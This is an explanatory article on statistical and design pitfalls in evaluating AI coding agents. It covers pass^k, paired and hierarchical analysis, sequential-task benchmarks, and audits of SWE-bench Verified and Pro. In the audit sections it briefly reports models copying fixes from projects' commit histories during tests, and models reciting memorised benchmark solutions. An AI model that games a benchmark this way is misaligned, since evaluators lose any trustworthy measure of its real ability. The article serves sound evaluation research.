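If an agent passes each of two tasks three times out of four, its chance of passing a task four times in a row is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 0.32. An agent that always passes one task and passes the other half the time has the same average score but a higher pass^4. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass^k from a published average.

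All of this assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed. Suppose that the second run simply copies the first. With a pass rate of 0.5, both runs pass half the time and both fail half the time, so the observed pass^2 is 0.5 on average instead of 0.25. The average pass rate is still 0.5 and gives no hint of the problem. More generally, if *r* is the correlation between two runs of a task with pass rate *p*, the chance that both pass is

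$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Evaluators can check whether runs are connected by repeating the whole batch separately. If many tasks pass every time in one batch and fail every time in the next, the runs within each batch are probably connected. Similar results within a task don't prove this, since an easy task produces many passes anyway.

Because pass^k requires an agent to succeed on all k attempts, it also magnifies the effect of faults in the tasks. If an ambiguous instruction makes a capable agent fail one time in five, its pass rate on that task falls to 80%, but its pass^5 falls to 33%. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused pass^5 to be underestimated by nearly 50% for leading agents.

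A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes. It suits code generation, where someone can test several candidate programs and keep the one that works. D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k makes little sense for agents that change things as they work. If an airline agent cancels the wrong flight twice before moving the right one, the customer would not consider that a success.

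### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out of the comparison because a hard task lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences.

In an invented example, agents A and B each attempt 500 unrelated tasks once.

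| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 300 | 50 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 |

Agent A scores 70% and agent B scores 66% on the same tasks. If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, the 4-point lead has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 9.8, so the agents may be equally good. The paired calculation takes into account that the agents' results differ on only 80 tasks. It gives a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, which excludes zero.

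The gain from pairing depends on how far the same tasks are hard for both agents. In METR's original suite, the average correlation between models' results on the tasks was about 0.73. At that correlation, if the two models' results have equal variances, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference by almost half.

A paired comparison still has to allow for groups. If A is better than B mainly on Django tasks, the differences between their scores will be similar within the Django group. The evaluator can apply the clustered formula to these differences instead of the scores. If the 500 tasks came in 50 groups of ten, a within-group correlation of just 0.05 between the differences would widen the interval enough to include zero again.

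No one else can make this comparison if a developer publishes only an average. Other evaluators need each task's result and a label showing which group the task belongs to.

### Hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors work well for a single overall score when there are many groups of tasks. Evaluators often also want a score for each group, and some groups may have only a few tasks. A hierarchical model estimates all the groups' scores together, using data from the other groups to inform each estimate. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

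Imagine an airline agent that passes 70% of all tasks and all three of the tasks about baggage. Three passes are weak evidence for a 100% pass rate on baggage, but ignoring them would be wasteful. A simple version of partial pooling gives the group's own result a weight of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

and gives the overall average the rest. With *m* = 3 and ρ = 0.3, the weight is 0.56 and the estimate for baggage is about 87%. If the agent had passed 30 out of 30, the weight would be 0.93 and the estimate about 98%.

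*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for fitting such models to evaluation results. The method is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a range of plausible values, the prior, and uses the results to narrow it. Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's approach relies on large samples, roughly 20 to 30 results per group, which evaluators may not be able to afford when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

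One of their examples shows how unequal group sizes distort an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated accuracy of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated accuracy of 84%. A plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 66%. The midpoint is better only if coding and reasoning matter equally, and the evaluator could get it by averaging the two accuracies. The model adds an estimate of the uncertainty, but two domains contain very little information about how much domains vary in general, so that estimate depends heavily on the prior.

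Luettgau and colleagues recommend treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule can mislead when there are few runs. Both intervals are then wide, and one may lie inside the other because there isn't enough data to tell the models apart. To claim equivalence, an evaluator should first decide how small a difference would be unimportant, then check that the interval for the difference between the models stays within that limit.

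A later paper that uses the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods, including on an agent benchmark. A hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than a cluster bootstrap's. Stable estimates are useful when runs are expensive, but they aren't necessarily accurate, because partial pooling stabilises them partly by pulling them towards one another.

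Hierarchical models can also include details that a simple average leaves out. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data with a model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, which family it belongs to and features specific to that task. The model also allows runs by the same AI on the same task to resemble one another more than the AI's ability and the task's difficulty would predict. This resemblance doesn't imply that one run affected another, because an AI may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian consider the assumption that all results are independent certainly wrong, but note that the estimated success curves may still be right. A method that ignores groups can therefore estimate an agent's ability reasonably well and still greatly overstate the precision of that estimate.

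## Isolated tasks and work done in sequence

Evaluators restore the environment before every task so that each result counts as separate evidence, but nobody does this in real work. If an airline agent moves a passenger to the wrong flight on Monday, it may have to deal with her complaint on Thursday. In τ-bench, the test harness restores the database before each task, so Monday's mistake would have no effect on Thursday's task.

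A clean start removes several parts of the job. The agent doesn't have to find its own mistakes or deal with their consequences, and it has no earlier decisions to remember. On SWE-bench, it never has to extend code it wrote in a hurry, because people wrote everything in the project except the fix. No later work relies on the records it changes. Independence makes the score easier to interpret, but it may also change the ability being measured. Some benchmarks therefore let the results of one task carry over into the next. This carry-over is deliberate, unlike leftover files from an unrelated run, and evaluators can still keep each sequence of tasks independent of the others.

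### The same work done both ways

In *SWE-Milestone* (called EvoClaw in an earlier version), Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents do the same programming work in isolation and in sequence. They grouped the changes between releases of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work such as moving to a new version of a database library. A milestone changes 27 files on average, and many depend on earlier ones.

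In the isolated mode, the agent starts each milestone from prepared code in which the earlier work is already done correctly. In the continuous mode, it starts once and keeps building on its own code. Submitting a milestone unlocks those that depend on it, even if the work is wrong. The test harness grades a copy of each submission in a separate container, so grading doesn't disturb the agent's workspace.

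The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares these with the existing tests that break:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1}$$

A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Agents scored above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score in the continuous mode, where they worked in sequence, was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% in isolation to 21.1% in the continuous mode. No agent got more than 13.4% of the milestones completely right in that mode. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

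The difficulty of later milestones is unlikely to explain the result, since agents in the isolated runs, which started from correct code, kept earning points at a steady rate on the same milestones. In the continuous mode, agents kept adding new features but broke more and more of what already worked.

The modes differed in more than their starting code. In the continuous mode, the agent kept one long conversation, which the scaffold compressed as it filled up, and could choose among the open milestones. It could fix an old mistake in later work but could not resubmit the milestone where the mistake occurred. Memory seems to have helped for a while, since agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than in isolation around the middle of a sequence, though they needed more near the end. The gap between the scores is therefore the net effect of inherited damage, retained memory and the other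 differences.

The size of the gap also depends on how Deng and colleagues built and scored the benchmark. Annotators revised the instructions until strong agents typically scored 80% to 90% in isolation, so the high isolated score partly results from the design. The scoring can also count one mistake many times. Suppose an agent fixes all 17 new tests in a milestone, but 50 of roughly 6,200 existing tests fail because of an earlier mistake. Its precision is 18/68, or 26%, and its score is 42%, although more than 99% of the existing tests pass. If the agent never repairs the mistake, those 50 tests can lower its score on every later milestone, whereas in isolation the same mistake would lower its score only once.

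### Living with an early design

Even in SWE-Milestone's continuous mode, the agent starts with a mature project that people designed, whereas in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) it starts with an empty folder. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation, so any decision it needs to remember must be recoverable from its files.

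In one problem, the agent builds a code-search program. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program will pass the first checkpoint but have to rewrite much of its work at the second and again at the fifth. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent is free to choose a bad design.

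None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem but only 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. These results include no comparison with a clean start, so some of the decline may come from harder specifications rather than the agents' earlier code.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. It rose in 77% of the sequences, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects. Telling agents to avoid sloppy code made their code tidier but didn't make them more successful. With that instruction, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, while the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Untidy code may still become harder to maintain over the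 years, but over three to eight checkpoints, measures like structural erosion are a poor substitute for testing whether the next change works.

### Large tasks, feedback and shared records

A long task doesn't necessarily require an agent to build on its earlier submissions. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks that each require an agent to implement an entire software release, with an average of 21 changed files. GPT-5.2 resolved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scaffolds, and every SWE-EVO task starts from a clean release. The gap is evidence that agents struggle with large changes, but it can't show how much worse they perform when they build on their own mistakes.

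*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups its 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, each a sequence of up to five tasks. In one scenario, the agent builds a board game and then adds features to it in four further tasks. An average scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. If the agent scores below 60% on a task, a simulated user tells it which grading criteria it missed and why, and the agent tries again. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%. Because the feedback is based on the same criteria as the score, this result applies to work that a very well-informed supervisor checks at each stage. An agent working without that feedback would carry more of its errors into later tasks.

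The parts of a single task can also depend on one another. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents, and one agent working alone, on 48 business and software tasks. Each task has three to ten substantial branches, which use one another's results and often share records. In one run, different agents handled volunteers' bookings and calendars, and the dates still disagreed for six of 20 volunteers after a round of corrections. In another, the inspections were consistent with one another, but 39 of 48 contradicted the allocations they were supposed to be based on. Testing each branch separately with correct inputs would not have revealed either problem.

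No system fully resolved more than three of the 48 tasks. Chen and colleagues also examined 50 tasks from each of several older benchmarks and found that 98% of those from SWE-bench Verified consisted of a single piece of work or steps done mainly in sequence.

### Why step scores don't predict the chain

Suppose a job has ten steps and an agent passes each one 90% of the time from a clean start. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, its chance of finishing the whole job correctly is

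$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Agents can sometimes repair earlier mistakes, however. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the system is correct after step *i*, with $g_0 = 1$. Let *r* be the chance that an agent working on a broken system completes the current step and also repairs all the earlier damage. Then

$$g_i = 0.9\,g_{i-1} + r\,(1 - g_{i-1})$$

Even steps that pass their tests may each leave the code a little harder to extend, so that the pass rate falls from 90% at the first step to 88% at the second and 72% at the tenth. The table compares these cases.

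| What happens along the way | System correct after ten steps |
|---|---|
| No repair | 35% |
| Repair with *r* = 0.2 | 68% |
| Repair with *r* = 0.5 | 83% |
| No repair, and the pass rate falls by 2 points per step | 12% |

The isolated score is 90% in every row. An evaluator who knows only that score can't tell which row applies, because an agent that starts clean has no damage from earlier work to repair or be hindered by.

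The success rate for the whole job also depends on whether the steps fail independently. If each of the ten steps has a 90% score, each fails in ten of 100 attempts. All 100 attempts fail if every failure falls in a different attempt, but 90 succeed if the same ten attempts account for all the failures. Even without repair or accumulated damage, step scores of 90% are compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90% for the whole job.

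### Scoring a sequence

The simplest method is to treat the whole sequence as one unit, which passes only if everything in it is correct. This suits a claim about finished work, but it can't distinguish between weak agents. For example, all 15 models on SlopCodeBench would score zero.

Partial credit gives more information, but the result depends heavily on what earns credit. Orlanski and colleagues graded the same GPT 5.5 work in three ways.

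| Tests that have to pass at a checkpoint | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| All tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% |
| All tests for the current checkpoint | 28.1% |
| Core tests for the current checkpoint | 66.8% |

They call the middle figure "correct in isolation", but it differs from an isolated score like SWE-Milestone's because the agent is still working on its own earlier code instead of starting from a correct version.

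Partial credit also needs a rule for agents that damage existing work. Le and colleagues give credit for the share of required tests an agent fixes, but none if it breaks any existing test. Chen and colleagues report progress and full resolution separately. When they deliberately damaged existing error records in one finished software task, the task failed, but its progress score stayed at 100% because all five goals were still met.

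Averaging over steps can also make the position of a mistake matter more than its seriousness. In the ten-step job, if one failure makes every later step fail too, an agent loses all its credit for a mistake at the first step and only a tenth for a mistake at the last. An agent that would pass 90% of the steps from clean starts then passes 59% of them on average.

The evaluator can find the first failure by saving a copy of the agent's work after every step and grading the copies. She then reruns each later step from a correct state. If the agent passes a step from the correct state but fails it in the sequence, the likely cause is something left over from an earlier step. If it fails both times, the step may be too hard for it, or the task may be faulty. Each comparison needs several runs.

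These restarts should supplement the continuous run, not replace it. As Orlanski and colleagues point out, replacing the agent's code with a reference solution removes the link between the agent's early decisions and its later problems. It also changes the code's design as well as removing the mistake. To find out whether a particular bug caused the later failures, the evaluator can fix that bug in the agent's own code and continue from there.

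### Fewer observations and early faults

Measuring agents on sequences of tasks is expensive and yields few separate observations. A full run of SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with a leading model, and its 98 milestones come from only seven projects, so the effective sample size may be far below 98. No model solved any of the 36 problems on SlopCodeBench, but for a single model, zero out of 36 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

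A fault in one task of a sequence can also affect the tasks after it. If the second of ten isolated tasks has a wrong test, an agent loses at most a tenth of its score. In a sequence, the same test may stay in the suite and fail every later step as well, so the agent would lose nine-tenths. An ambiguous instruction can do similar harm by leading a capable agent to build something incompatible with the later tasks.

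Benchmark developers can reduce the second problem by checking the sequence as a whole. For SWE-Milestone, annotators first had a strong agent attempt each milestone alone, then replayed every project from beginning to end to find missing dependencies and gaps in the instructions. They revised 71% of the milestones at least once. The first round of revisions moved milestone scores by about 5 points and the second by at most 2, which suggests that few faults of the kind they were looking for still had much effect on scores. If someone finds a fault after publication, the evaluator can correct it and restart from the last good state, but this keeps only the results from before the fault.

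The shortage of observations is harder to fix, because repeating the same sequences can't replace new projects. Even so, hundreds of isolated tasks can't settle a claim about continuing work, because they precisely estimate a different quantity. A reasonable compromise is to use many isolated tasks to measure how well an agent handles single steps, and fewer sequences, with restarts, to estimate how much it gains or loses by building on its own work.

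## Where tasks come from and how they are selected

Whether an evaluation uses isolated tasks or long sequences, someone has to make the tasks and decide which to keep. Both steps affect how well the tasks measure the intended ability and determine what kind of work the score covers.

### Four sources of tasks

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from software repositories. A programmer who fixes a bug on GitHub normally submits a pull request, a proposed change that other project members review before accepting. *SWE-bench* (2023) pairs bug reports with the pull requests that resolved them and grades the agent's work with the project's own tests. According to *AIOS* (2024), the benchmark's developers started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the 2,294 (about 2.5%) that resolved a reported issue, contributed tests, installed properly and made at least one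 failing test pass. These tasks are real work and can be collected automatically, but the score depends on tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. The solutions are also public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

Experts can instead write tasks specially for a benchmark. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, specialists privately write tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the risk that models have already seen the answers, though it takes a lot of work. Scores on such tasks depend on what the experts consider typical of their jobs and how consistently the reviewers grade.

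A third source is records of people using agents. Liu and colleagues built REALCLI from command-line logs. They reduced each log to a goal, a starting state, constraints and signs of failure, then extracted recurring patterns and used them to generate new instructions, environments, reference solutions and graders. They checked that the reference solution passed each task and that an agent that did nothing failed it. The tasks resemble what people do at the command line, but nobody asked for these exact tasks, so the score depends on how well the reconstruction preserved what made the original work difficult. Using real requests directly avoids this problem, but Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealSWE* that benchmarks of this kind, such as the one from the coding tool Cursor, are closed to outside inspection.

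Models can also generate tasks without any logs, in almost unlimited numbers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* and found that many automatically generated ones contain only simplified fragments of real work. Tasks written by people often involved more fields and more skills. If the same model writes a generated task's instructions, reference solution and grader, it may make the same mistake in all three, and the reference solution will then pass even though the task is wrong.

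### Changes written for colleagues

A bug report usually starts a conversation. Other programmers ask the reporter what she meant, suggest alternatives and comment on drafts of the fix. By the time they accept a fix, they have settled points that the report didn't cover, such as what to call a new function or how to handle an odd case, and the tests reflect those decisions. A benchmark gives the agent the original report and checks its work with the final tests. The agent doesn't see the discussion and can't ask anyone about it.

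OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers originally write the tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other changes that solve the same problem.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how this happens. The report is a request for the program's diagrams to show the type of each variable. The programmer who made this change added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The report doesn't mention the name, so an agent can produce the right diagrams and still fail because the tests can't find the function.

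In another case, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The original programmers knew about all three, since their pull request listed them.

SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The requirements often went far beyond what the tests check and described how the reference solution works internally. This detail can make a task with a strict test usable, but it also settles some of the design decisions the agent would otherwise make, so a pass is weaker evidence that the agent could have worked out a solution from the bug report alone.

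### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task independently, and that OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026, progress on these 500 had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the tasks.

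OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

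OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so these percentages do not apply to all 500 problems. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the reviewers were right, that is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably reject fewer correct solutions, but some may accept incorrect ones, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

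Even at this minimum, if no agent could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark as well. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

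In one review, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those the project's conventions would fill. After several passes, a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline labeled 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before consulting the pipeline's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures.

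The faults fall mainly into four types:

- Overly strict tests require details that the instructions don't specify, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

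In one task, the agent must convert entries in a table of contents into text. The instructions specify an exact layout with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

The engineers and the pipeline identified the same type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline identified as the main problem in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks than either review found.

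The best agent must have passed some of the tasks that the audit found to be broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (about 587 passes) in eight months. An agent that passed every other task but none of the broken 30% would score only about 70%.

| | Pipeline's count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, if the agent passed all the others | 56 | 105 |
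| Broken tasks passed, if the agent passed 90% of the others | 109 | 153 |

Low-coverage tests, the most common fault the LessWrong audit found, make a task easier to pass rather than impossible. In one of the audit's examples, the agent has to let people register on a website without an email address, but both tests supply an address, so neither checks the new feature.

Lenient tests can't account for all the passes, though. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the pipeline's count and 69 by the engineers', which leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, on tasks with other faults. Sometimes an agent can guess what a strict test requires from the style of the surrounding code or the listed requirements. It may also remember the original fix from its training, or find it during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is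 broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

OpenAI stood to gain from the retirement of SWE-bench Pro because its own models compete on the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

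This is a good reason to look for independent evidence, such as the LessWrong post, which appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and months before OpenAI changed its mind. The post describes a test for the software project Flipt that requires a wrong answer, because the benchmark uses a copy made before the programmers corrected the test. A reader who had audited the whole benchmark commented that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. These informal audits used different standards, so they are better evidence that faults are common than of any exact percentage.

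### Solutions seen in training

The February audit also examined whether models had already learned the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the option and suggested that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2.

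OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit information from each model. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced the fix from only a task's ID number.

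GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks, and researchers reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but weaker evidence of how much this raised the scores, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out without having seen it.

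Exposure matters most where the tests are faulty. A capable agent can pass a sound task without having seen the fix, but to pass the Pylint task it has to produce the name `get_annotation`, and remembering the original code is one of the few ways to arrive at that name. Once models pass most of the sound tasks, further gains may come increasingly from memory, and this concern was one of OpenAI's main reasons for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of exposure on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

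One defence is to use tasks that are newer than the model. *SWE-bench* proposed this in 2023, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection of new tasks. But new tasks from pull requests still combine a report written early in the discussion with tests written at the end of it. Each batch may also be easier or harder than the last, so an evaluator has to run older models on it before comparing them with newer ones.

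New tasks also reduce the advantage of tuned scaffolds, since, as *SWE-rebench* notes, developers often tune theirs on parts of SWE-bench.

### Bug reports and ordinary requests

Bug reports from well-run projects may leave out details needed to pass the tests, but they still contain more information than most users give an agent. Kim and colleagues compared 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were as sparse.

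To measure the effect on scores, they rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks as ordinary requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each description by the kind of information they contained. For a bug, the categories were the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behavior, the user's setup, and other information. The new version described the problem in the casual style of the real requests, and about a quarter of the time it also included the other information. The code and the reference solution stayed the same.

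All seven models in the experiment did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. The ranking also changed, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between MiMo and Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the averages in their results table imply a shift of only 1.5, so the new ranking needs confirmation.

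With four of the models, they removed one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the request | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Bug fix: casual wording, same information | 0.0 points |
| Bug fix: miscellaneous information, setup and steps to reproduce also removed | −1.8 points |
| Bug fix: desired behavior then removed as well | −8.0 points |
| New feature: casual wording, same information | −1.8 points |
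| New feature: reason for wanting it removed | −3.4 points |

Desired behavior had a large, significant effect for all four models, while the reason for a new feature had a clear effect for only one. None of the changes in wording had a significant effect, so casual writing seems to do little harm as long as the user explains what the program should do.

Some of the 8-point drop probably comes from the tests rather than weaker programming. When a request doesn't specify the desired behavior, several fixes may be reasonable, but the tests were written for the original one, so the others can fail. (The experiments that removed information from instructions have the same problem.) Real users can also add details after their first message, whereas these agents had to finish without asking questions. The result applies best to a user who sends a short request and comes back later for the finished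 work. It may not hold for the strongest models, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

Kim and colleagues used only tasks whose original description contained every category of information, which left 403 of 1,229. They excluded 22 of these after checks by an AI judge. They found that the selected tasks were no easier or smaller than the rest and were not concentrated in particular projects, which makes a serious bias from this step less likely.

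### Keeping tasks that a program can check

SWE-bench's filter had a much larger effect on the kind of work in the benchmark. A change could qualify only if it made a failing test pass. Clearer documentation and tidier code rarely do that, however useful they are, so the benchmark contains little evidence of how well agents produce them.

Wang and colleagues looked for similar gaps across the 43 benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and used GPT-5 to match them to fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. People checked 90 examples, and their judgments matched GPT-5's about 90% of the time.

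The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Very few come from other fields, even though much of the work in those fields is done on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

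Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' preference for work that is easy to describe in an instruction and easy to verify. A program can easily check whether code passes a test, but not whether a manager's decision was wise. Benchmarks also cover a narrow range of skills, mostly finding information and working with computers. They largely neglect dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

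The number of tasks is a poor guide to breadth. GDPval has 220 tasks and covers 47.8% of the categories of work in the analysis, while SWE-bench has 2,294 and covers 13.0%. However, a single task is enough for a category to count as covered, so a benchmark with broad coverage can still provide little evidence of how well an agent does in any one field.

Narrow coverage weakens a claim about office work in general, though not a claim about fixing bugs in Python projects. Adding more coding benchmarks to the average won't fix this. An evaluator would need tasks from the missing fields, even if people have to grade them.

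### Keeping tasks that models fail

Benchmark developers also want tasks that are hard enough to tell good agents apart. Liu and colleagues ran several agents several times on each candidate task and classified the task as easy, medium or hard. They kept the medium and hard tasks and sent the easy ones back to be made harder. The average pass rate of about 47% on their benchmark therefore partly reflects how hard they chose to make the tasks.

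Filtering tasks with a single model can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose two models, A and B, each pass half of 100 candidate tasks on average. The developer runs A once and keeps the tasks it fails, typically about 50. The table shows the expected scores in two invented cases. In the first, both models have a 50% chance of passing each task, so A's failures are due to chance. In the second, A passes half of the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, while B's pass rates are reversed.

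| | A, pure luck | B, pure luck | A, different strengths | B, different strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Kept tasks, counting A's original run | 0% | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Kept tasks, with a new run of A | 50% | 50% | 32% | 68% |

If the developer counts A's original run, A scores zero by construction, although it is as good as B. A new run removes the effect of bad luck but not that of A's particular weaknesses, because 40 of the 50 kept tasks come from the half that A finds difficult. A fair comparison in the second case would show a tie, but B leads by 36 points.

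Keeping only the tasks a model fails also concentrates faulty tasks. If 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are impossible and a model passes 80% of the other 950, it fails 240 tasks, including the 50 impossible ones. Filtering therefore raises the share of impossible tasks from 5% to 21%.

Studies of tests without agents suggest that filtering a test with a model does bias it against that model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that this kind of filtering could change how models rank. A tested model's rank never improved when it shared a base model with the filter.

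A filter based on one model may not work for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice items that a model could answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% of the remaining items right this way. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right without seeing the questions.

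The effect doesn't show up everywhere. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models from five families for filtering and checked whether this had helped them. Claude Sonnet 4, which was used as a filter, scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1, which was not, scored 9.36. Some of the other filtering families scored below the models from unrelated families. This counts against a large and consistent advantage, but Sonnet and Opus differ in other ways, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller one. Filtering with several models should at least spread any bias among them.

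### Keeping tasks that reviewers agree on

Human review can remove faulty tasks without favoring a particular model, but it also changes the mix of tasks. When OpenAI reduced SWE-bench to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's score with the best open-source scaffold rose from 16% to 33.2%. Part of that increase presumably came from removing unfair tasks, but part may have come from removing hard but fair ones, since reviewers can find more to object to in a long, complicated task. OpenAI classed 196 of the 500 tasks as fixes that take less than 15 minutes and only 45 as taking more than an hour.

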